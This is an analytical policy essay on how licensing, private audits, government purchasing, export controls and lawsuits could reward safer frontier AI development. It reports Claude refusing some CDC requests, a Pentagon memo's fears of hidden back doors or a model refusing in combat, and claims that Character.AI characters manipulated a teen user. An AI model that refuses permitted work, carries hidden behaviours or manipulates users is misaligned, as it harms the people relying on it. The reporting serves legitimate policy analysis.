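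Such an order can cost a developer much more after release than before it. Suppose again that the developer with $40 billion in yearly sales loses 5 per cent of its sales while a release is delayed, and that half of the lost sales would have been profit. A 45-day order before release then costs it about $123 million in profit. If the order instead withdraws a model that brings in half of its sales for 45 days, and customers don't move to its older models, it loses about $1.2 billion in profit. With the same 0.2 probability of either order, the expected losses are $25 million and $247 million. The threat of withdrawal therefore gives developers a much stronger reason to find dangers before release than the threat of delay does.

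Under the bill's unusual standard for the largest developers, verifiers would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could meet that test by making the model safer or more useful. If a model were expected to produce $50 billion in benefits, most of them to paying customers, the test could allow nearly $50 billion in expected harm to strangers. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but the patient who takes the risk usually gets the benefit too.

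Senate negotiators have discussed a different approach, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would impose a duty to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block unsafe releases, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

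Anthropic's draft bill would make blocking a model harder. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that only the Commerce Department could seek a halt, and only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk. Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from political pressure, which matters if an administration dislikes a particular company. But the department would have to prove its case about a technology the developer understands better, and the model could stay on sale in the meantime.

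The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is closer to a licensing requirement. Powerful models would have to go through government testing before reaching the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. None of these proposals had become law by late November.

### Private auditors and safe harbours

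Government agencies struggle to hire people who understand frontier models. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose addressing this by licensing private regulators. The government would set the results they must achieve, such as a maximum rate of a certain kind of accident, and every AI developer would have to hire a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw licences from those that failed.

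Developers may hire the most lenient private regulator. To prevent this, the government's threat to withdraw a regulator's licence has to outweigh the business that leniency brings in. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) studied the problem with an evolutionary model in *Both Eyes Open*. If the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe developers, developers become safe when regulators look hard, and the regulators then earn nothing, which removes their incentive to look. *Both Eyes Open* recommends paying regulators by default and withholding payment when one misses unsafe conduct it should have found.

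Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to carry too much risk, unless it had found the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored by the developer. That exception would give the verifier a strong reason to put its doubts in writing, unlike lawyers who discourage written reports after a cyberattack.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, would make the system voluntary. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that developers certified by a licensed private body should be immune from tort claims over their customers' misuse of a model. This safe harbour would make relief from liability a reward for certification. A developer that expects to pay $200 million a year for misuse would be willing to spend $150 million on meeting the certifier's standard.

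The safe harbour's appeal depends on how much developers expect to lose in lawsuits without it. If victims could recover just $100 million, the same developer would stay out of the scheme. The immunity also removes the incentive to go beyond the standard. Suppose a certified developer discovers a $20 million precaution that would prevent $60 million of misuse. Without the safe harbour, it might take the precaution to avoid damages, but with it, the developer would spend $20 million and save nothing. Victims of misuse would also lose their claim against the party best able to pay, so the standard would have to be high enough to make up for this.

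Early drafts of California's SB 813 offered certified developers a defence in court. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version in September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set criteria for independent verification organizations by January 2028, but no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. A good audit therefore gives a developer some protection, but a judge or jury can still ask whether the developer should have done more. This partial protection seems better than full immunity while nobody knows how reliable the audits are.

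A companion law regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California will open a register by January 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not sell audits of compliance with state AI law. Auditors must avoid financial ties that would impair their independence. The state's Senate Judiciary Committee described an earlier draft as preparation in case a later law made audits compulsory. Virginia is studying whether to create verification organizations, according to DLA Piper (2026). Of these states, only Illinois currently requires the largest developers to buy an audit.

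### Do fixed costs protect the largest firms?

Complying with a rule often costs a small firm nearly as much as a large one. If frameworks, audits and lawyers cost $20 million a year, a company with $40 billion in revenue spends 0.05 per cent of it on compliance, while a company with $500 million spends 4 per cent. Large firms might even welcome such a rule.

There is good evidence that regulation can favour large firms. Lacy Glenn Thomas's *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) found that the FDA's stricter rules in the 1960s severely reduced the research productivity of smaller drug companies, while larger ones suffered much less and benefited from weaker competition. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) studied the EU's 2018 data protection law, which covers firms of every size. Shortly after the law took effect, websites were using 15 per cent fewer outside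 technology suppliers, and the supplier market was 17 per cent more concentrated.

The AI laws differ from both precedents because they exempt small firms from most duties. A co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, says it covers only a "handful of companies" and leaves start-ups alone. A company that just qualifies for the bill's large tier has spent $1 billion on AI in three years, so $60 million of compliance costs over that period would add 6 per cent to its AI spending. The same amount would add 0.6 per cent for a company that just qualifies for the top tier, though that company also has to pay a verifier. Computing power and staff are much larger obstacles for newcomers than these compliance costs. The objection would be stronger against a true licence, because a start-up would have to survive months or years of review before it could sell its main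 product.

Exempting small firms is risky because they can also build dangerous models. The state laws measure size by revenue, so a laboratory with billions from investors and no product is exempt from the framework and audit duties. The FRONTIER Act counts spending, but it also requires more than $50 million in revenue before those duties apply. Anthropic's framework, as Baker Botts describe it, closes this gap by covering developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly research spending exceeds $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act also lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let developers train equally dangerous models with less than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them.

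## What does government purchasing reward?

A government can set safety requirements for the AI it buys even if it can't agree on a licensing law. If its agencies buy only from developers that meet those requirements, the purchases raise m, the profit available only to safe developers. They can also change products that the government doesn't buy.

### How one buyer can change everyone's product

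Much safety work costs nearly the same for one customer as for a million. Once a developer has built a good test for dangerous abilities, for example, it can use that test on every new model. A single large contract can pay for building the test, and the developer's other customers also benefit.

In the running example, government contracts worth $300 million a year, or 0.75 per cent of the developer's sales, would cover the $150 million cost of safety if half of that revenue is profit. If safety also delays a release by six weeks, the contracts would have to be worth about $530 million.

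Even large government purchases will make commercial models safer only if the agency can write the safety requirement down and check it. Otherwise a careless developer can win the contract with a false claim. The developer must also sell roughly the same product to everyone. If it can add the safe trait to a special government version for $20 million, it will probably do that and leave its commercial model unchanged.

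### Cars, computers and buildings

In 1964 Congress told the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys supplies for federal agencies, to set safety standards for the cars it bought. GSA listed 17 features, including padded dashboards and dual brakes. The government bought well under 1 per cent of new American cars, yet manufacturers soon fitted many of the features to all their cars. Building separate versions would have been awkward, and the companies could also see regulation coming. In 1966 Congress ordered national safety standards and told officials to base the first ones on existing standards, which included GSA's.

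Airbags also got help from purchasing and regulation. General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s before giving up. In the mid-1980s GSA bought 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's-side airbags, about 0.05 per cent of a year's American car sales, and Ford later offered the option to private buyers. The order guaranteed Ford a customer for a product that the public had not wanted. In 1984 the Transportation Department also told manufacturers to phase in airbags or automatic seat belts, and that rule probably did far more than the order to spread airbags.

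Computers are a clearer case, because no law required private buyers or manufacturers to follow the government's lead. In April 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies, together the world's largest buyer of computers, to choose machines that met the Energy Star standard, which required an idle computer to drop to 30 watts or less. The feature was cheap and easy to measure, and manufacturers had little reason to build a separate machine for the government. Within a few years most new computers sold in the United States qualified. Later surveys by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that few office desktops went to sleep at night, so the computers saved less electricity than their sales suggest.

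The best statistical evidence comes from Simcoe and Toffel's *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014). Some Californian cities required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a private environmental standard. The rule didn't apply to private developers, but they registered significantly more LEED buildings than developers in similar cities without such a rule. More local building professionals also gained LEED credentials, so the cities' demand seems to have increased the supply of expertise that private clients could hire. Greener cities may attract greener developers anyway, so Simcoe and Toffel used matched cities and other statistical methods to reduce this bias. Government demand for independent tests of AI models could similarly create a supply of skilled testers.

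### GSA's clause for AI contracts

GSA issued its own contract terms for AI, clause 552.239-7001, on 28 September 2026, and they took effect on 19 October. The terms are policy until GSA withdraws them or makes a formal rule, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Industry objected to much of both drafts of the clause, from March and June. Mondaq (2026) and Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* describe what GSA changed.

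| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | March: AI sold to the government or used by a contractor in its work. June: any language model that processes government data | Only purchases where a language model is a material feature and handles government data directly |
| Foreign parts | March: no AI components made or controlled by non-US entities | No general ban; GSA had already dropped it in June |
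| Neutrality | June: a "neutral, nonpartisan tool", with no ideological bias added through training or prompts | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Incidents | June: report any incident affecting any contractor that handles government data | Report incidents that affect the model and may affect government data |
| Suspension | June: until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |

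Most of the clause protects government data. Subcontractors that handle this data must follow the clause, and hosting or maintenance companies may see the data only as far as the contract requires. The government also owns improvements derived from its data, except general gains in a model's ability. Some rules on foreign ownership remain, but contractors needn't apply them to fully open models.

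The clause contains little about human oversight. The closest duty that the law firm Wiley describes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* is that suppliers must give agencies the guidance, documents and technical means they need when compliance depends on how the agencies set up the model. Suppliers must also report their own material violations within 72 hours.

Two provisions are more relevant to catastrophic risk. A supplier may make a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, but must report it within seven days. The government may also run automated tests for safety, bias, truthfulness, unsolicited ideological content and "other factors determined by the Government". FedScoop mentions no minimum score, and developers can't design a model to pass these tests without knowing what they contain. A model could meet nearly all of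 these terms and still be good at helping someone build a biological weapon.

The neutrality terms show how hard it is to buy a trait that nobody can define. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that were truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The June draft would have made suppliers guarantee a model free of "ideological dogmas", although people disagree about which statements are dogmas. That duty would have given suppliers good reason to please whichever administration was in office. A requirement to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy is easier to meet, but it gives suppliers less reason to do anything new.

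The final clause also overrides a seller's commercial terms where the two conflict. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) found a similar rule in the March draft. Such a rule matters to developers that limit how customers may use their models. GSA published the March draft a week after the government punished a developer for such limits.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, which existed only in the contract. In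 July 2025, with the limits in place, the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon AI contract. In February he gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept. If it refused, he threatened to declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

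Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it, even if unrelated to defence. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

Here the extra profit was open only to developers that gave up a restriction, so for anyone who kept it m was negative.

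### The government's case

The government's basic argument is that law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier shouldn't add limits of its own. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael was blunter in November remarks to CNBC, which Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces. He said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who was in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers". The restriction he described is much wider than the two in the court record.

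The government also feared that Claude would fail soldiers during an operation. In a memorandum signed on 2 March, Michael called the model a black box in the hands of a hostile party and said it might contain hidden biases or back doors. He wrote that Anthropic might disable it or change its behaviour during combat, and that new data might make it worse. Government lawyers later dropped the claim that Anthropic could access a model after delivery, but still argued that the company could secretly train its "moral and policy judgments" into a model before delivery, regardless of the contract's terms.

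Officials pointed to three incidents. In 2025, Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to their limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The memorandum added that Anthropic had used private negotiations for publicity and could no longer be trusted. In court, the government said it would have seen the same risk if the company had refused without speaking publicly.

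Anthropic had answers to most of this. The disease-control agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and the company had worked to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation. Deployed models don't change on their own, and the Pentagon tests each new one before using it. In a March statement, Anthropic said it had never believed that a private company should take part in operational decisions.

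### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond first. The law before her covers only the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. She doubted that officials believed Anthropic was an adversary, since Michael had written to Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, that "we are very close here".

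On 25 September, however, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this law covers risks from "any person". The majority held that the Pentagon didn't need to show hostile intent, that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations, and that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused the contract term, not because of the company's speech. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges thought it reasonable to fear loss of life if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge would have required malice under this law too.

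This designation remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

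Even Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own supplier. The argument about soldiers' lives is a good reason for it not to buy a model whose limits it can't accept, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for payroll, as Hegseth's February order would have done. The appeals court upheld only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the same power could now be used against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

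Whether the limits count as a safe trait is partly political. The limit on autonomous weapons has the stronger claim to be one, since Anthropic based it on how often its model makes mistakes. Neither limit makes anyone safer if the Pentagon uses another company's model for the same purpose. But other developers will have noticed what happened to Anthropic when it refused. Trade associations of government contractors told the California court that their members feared similar treatment.

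### Are federal purchases large enough to change AI products?

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic. That is 0.25 per cent of revenue for a developer with $40 billion in sales, a cautious figure for the leading companies in 2026. If all other federal agencies together bought four times as much, the total would be $500 million, or 1.25 per cent of revenue, and would yield about $250 million in profit. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that direct federal purchases could pay for the $150 million of safety work in the running example, though not if that work also delayed releases by six weeks.

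Business with contractors adds much more. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of bans could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A loss of $2 billion to $5 billion, if that is what the phrase means, would be 5 to 12.5 per cent of $40 billion. Anthropic had a reason to give a high figure, and part of the loss would come from customers who were merely nervous. More than a hundred business customers had asked about the dispute, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

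Even a threat of that size did not make Anthropic drop its limits, which it said were part of the purpose for which it was founded. The ban did not keep investors away either. The company raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). The government also found it hard to do without Claude. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after talks had collapsed, and Lin noted press reports that the National Security Agency had begun using the company's newer Mythos model. A developer with an unusually capable product can apparently refuse terms that a weaker one would have to accept.

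The government's influence on products for everyone else is weaker still, because developers already make separate versions for government. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that had fewer restrictions than the commercial models and were monitored differently. An agency that asked for a better filter might get it only in the government version. It would have more effect on other products if it asked for things that a developer can't easily confine to one customer, such as protection of its training systems against theft, or independent tests of the base model used to make all its versions.

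## Can export controls reward safe practice?

Most frontier developers train their models on chips that American companies design, which gives the US government leverage over them. A denial control keeps chips or models from a rival no matter how the rival behaves. A conditional control lets buyers have them if they meet requirements such as protecting model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, knowing who their customers are, or proving where the chips are.

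An export control directly rewards safe practice only if access depends on it. If a Chinese developer can't buy a chip however carefully it works, the ban gives it no reason to work carefully. Denial may still reduce danger by slowing a rival and giving American developers more time for safety work. But careless American developers get the same extra time as careful ones, and neither has to spend it on safety.

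### Security in return for chips

The most ambitious conditional control came in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect a refusal. Countries in between, such as India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, had national caps on the chips they could buy.

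A company could avoid the caps by becoming a "validated end user", which required it to protect its data centres to roughly the level the US government requires for its most sensitive unclassified data. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes two kinds of validated status. American and allied companies could get a single authorization to build almost anywhere if they kept at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. Companies from the middle group could get permission for particular sites.

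A validated company from the middle group could obtain more than six times the computing power otherwise allowed to its entire country, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). The White House put the national cap at about 50,000 advanced chips and the limit for a validated company at about 320,000. Suppose the required security costs $150 million a year, as the safety work does in the running example. Even if the company would otherwise have won its country's whole quota, validation would let it buy 270,000 more chips, and a profit of about $560 a year on each would cover the security cost.

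The rule also required a licence to send the weights of the largest models abroad. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that this covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and that officials would normally refuse applications for countries outside the allied group. A developer could avoid this control by publishing the weights, but could then no longer protect them. The conditions for data centres concerned theft and diversion, so an operator could meet them all while hosting a model that nobody had tested for dangerous abilities.

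Companies were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025 and with some of the data-centre conditions from January 2026. Days before the May deadline, after industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). Nobody therefore knows whether the offer of more chips would have improved security.

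### The conditions in current licences

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began deciding case by case whether to license sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, which it had previously presumed it would refuse. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions for these licences, and some of the conditions resemble those of the Diffusion Rule.

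| Subject | Diffusion Rule | H200 licences |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre security | A set standard for validated operators | A description of the buyer's physical security |
| Model weights | A licence to send the largest closed models abroad | Cloud companies may not pass weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission |
| Customers | Checks for links to arms-embargoed countries | The buyer screens its customers, and the exporter lists remote users from eight places, including China |
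| Quantity | National caps, much higher for validated companies | At most half the computing power sold to US customers in the same type of chip |
| Testing | None of the models | A US laboratory checks the speed and memory of sample chips |

The H200 conditions reward safety much less. The limit on quantity protects American customers from shortages. The customer checks are mainly meant to keep military and intelligence users off the chips. The exporter has to describe the buyer's physical security, but the rule sets no minimum standard for it. The restriction on weights comes closest to rewarding a safe trait. Read literally, it could also stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model it trained on rented H200s, though it isn't clear that the Bureau intended this. The rule doesn't require anyone to check where the chips go after delivery.

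The government also charges a 25 per cent fee on H200 sales to China, which gives it a financial reason to approve a sale even when the buyer's precautions are poor.

### Chips that China approved slowly

The Bureau approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that exporters had applied to sell. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military links, and they account for 31 per cent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review.

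Few of these chips reached China. The records mark the approved orders as "not shipped" (Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing had been blocking imports but began to license them case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent received deliveries in August. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* also reports that most of the chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China.

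The Chinese government did more than the American conditions to limit H200 sales to China. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese-made chips already dominated the market there by August. That weakens any future offer to sell American chips with conditions attached. If a Chinese company can earn $1 billion with American chips and $900 million with Huawei's, it will accept conditions that cost up to $100 million and refuse any that cost more.

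### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips could still rent them in Malaysia, Singapore and other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau filed an interim rule to restrict this, and it took effect three days later. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if they know the centre provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100 or H200 chips, or five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, are enough to exceed that threshold.

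Chip sellers must now collect evidence of how a data centre screens its own customers. If the data centre refuses to provide it, officials will presume the seller knew the chips were for a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt. This gives data centres a good commercial reason to know who rents from them. But they have to check for Chinese ownership rather than dangerous work, so even a careful Chinese developer needs a licence, and a careless American developer can rent as many chips as it likes. The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States.

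Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil unless the buyer is a qualifying US-headquartered company.

The rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights and the validated data centre status (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). An exception for preapproved companies in the United Arab Emirates is the closest remaining provision to one that grants access in return for good conduct.

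The rule had quick effects. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia's B300 chips, and Samsung and TSMC reportedly halted some shipments to Chinese customers while awaiting licences (Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*). A court could still narrow the rule, because the Bureau used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service and had urged Congress to give it that authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

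On 23 November the Commerce Department added the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies to its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a licence to receive US goods. The listing works like a fine, since the companies lose business over what officials think they did. But Lau and colleagues report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months over suspected smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. If punishment takes that long, a smuggler can earn a lot in the meantime. The department says it followed proper procedure.

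### The bills attached to the defence budget

Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence authorization act. Congress had not yet passed the act, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation beyond the H200, to China for at least 18 months. A version that circulated in November would have made the ban permanent. It would also restrict remote access.
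- The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China by companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require advanced chips sent abroad to carry location tracking or some other way of detecting diversion.

The Overwatch and Match Acts are denial controls, and only the Chip Security Act would make access depend on a safeguard. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November, three days before its chief executive testified in the Senate, Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software. Location data doesn't show what someone is training on a chip, although it could help officials find training runs spread across many sites.

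### Did scarcity change how Chinese developers work?

Critics of denying chips to China often cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia had slowed the connections between these chips to comply with the first US controls. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says engineers reserved part of each chip to manage communication. It puts the final training run at 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, excluding earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

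The controls clearly influenced some of DeepSeek's engineering. It is less clear that they made Chinese developers much more efficient than they would have been anyway, because developers everywhere have reason to save computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. Much of that progress came from laboratories with plenty of chips. Chinese companies also still want better hardware, as Moonshot's lease and the 3.4 million chips in the licence applications show.

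Scarcity may also encourage developers to publish their models. A company with too few chips to serve millions of customers can publish the weights and let others run the model. But Meta published its Llama models while it was buying hundreds of thousands of chips, and Liang described openness as a way to attract talented people. Rivals that start late also often give products away to win users. An effect on openness is therefore plausible but has little evidence behind it, unlike the effect on efficiency, for which the case is fairly good. If scarcity had both effects, it made capable models cheaper to train and harder to withdraw.

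### Controls and agreements between states

Chip controls could also make it harder for the United States and China to agree on safety. At the two governments' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, China complained about American restrictions. But in November 2024, with the controls still in force, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the day the rule on rented chips took effect. Controls evidently don't prevent talks, though we can't tell from these events what the governments might have agreed without them.

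A government can also offer to relax controls in return for safety commitments, but the offer works only if the president has the power to make it. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* points out that the new bills would turn export limits into law that a future president couldn't trade away. This would protect the controls from lobbying by chip companies, but make them less useful for rewarding China if it accepted inspections or limits on dangerous training.

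### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States has tried a conditional export control on software before. In the early 1990s companies could generally export encryption only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke one such key in eight days with borrowed computers. From the end of 1996 the government let companies export 56-bit encryption, which has 65,536 times as many possible keys, if they promised to develop "key recovery" systems that would let officials unlock the data with legal authority.

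Few customers wanted a product with a built-in way for officials to read their messages, and they could buy from other countries. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. The US government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products in 1998 and most remaining limits on retail products in 2000. But in 2015 researchers found that about a third of web servers with trusted certificates still accepted weak export-grade keys, which attackers could exploit.

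Encryption was easy to copy, so foreign suppliers soon undercut the American offer. Advanced chips are much harder to make, which should let the government impose stricter conditions for longer. The condition itself also matters, because key recovery made the product worse for its buyer, whereas a developer may want protection against theft of model weights anyway.

### Satellites after 1999

In 1998 Congress learned that two American satellite makers had helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches. It moved commercial communications satellites and their parts to the munitions list from March 1999, so the State Department licensed their export like that of weapons, even to allies. European companies responded by developing satellites without American parts, and customers could launch these satellites on cheaper Chinese rockets.

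Estimates of the damage vary widely. *The Economist*, in *Earthbound* (2008), put the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing at an average of 83 per cent before 1999 and 50 per cent afterwards. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents manufacturers, reported a fall from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. Because its figures start in 1995, some of that decline may predate the change in the law. Demand also collapsed after the telecommunications boom ended in 2000, and European makers were improving anyway. Buyers worldwide order only a couple of dozen large commercial satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts can move the share by many percentage points. American companies probably lost business because of the controls, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

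In 2013 Congress allowed most commercial satellites to be taken off the munitions list but kept the ban on sending them to China. The Match Act is meant to avoid the same loss of business to allied countries. It would give American officials time to negotiate matching rules with allies, then impose the controls on foreign companies even if the allies haven't agreed. ASML expects about 20 per cent of this year's revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government would be accepting a real loss if it agreed to match the rules.

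## Have AI developers changed their conduct because of law?

A developer that adds a safeguard after a lawsuit may fear damages, but it may also fear bad publicity, resignations, lost customers or another accident. A change that follows a law or lawsuit is therefore only weak evidence that the law or lawsuit caused it.

The timing of a change is stronger evidence that law caused it when the change comes just before a legal deadline and no accident or scandal explains it. It would also be useful to compare a developer that was sued with one that received the same bad publicity but faced no lawsuit. Internal documents would be the best evidence, because they could show managers weighing the cost of a safeguard against the damages they expected to pay. Few such documents from AI developers have become public.

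### Is a chatbot a product?

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets people chat with invented characters. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had started using the app soon after he turned 14 and died by suicide in February 2024. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports her claim that the company designed the app to manipulate users, with characters that passed themselves off as real people. She also sued Google and the app's founders, and her claims include strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death.

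Strict liability generally covers products but not ideas. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled that Character.AI was a product insofar as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". A missing age check would be such a defect. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that Conway dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress but let several others proceed.

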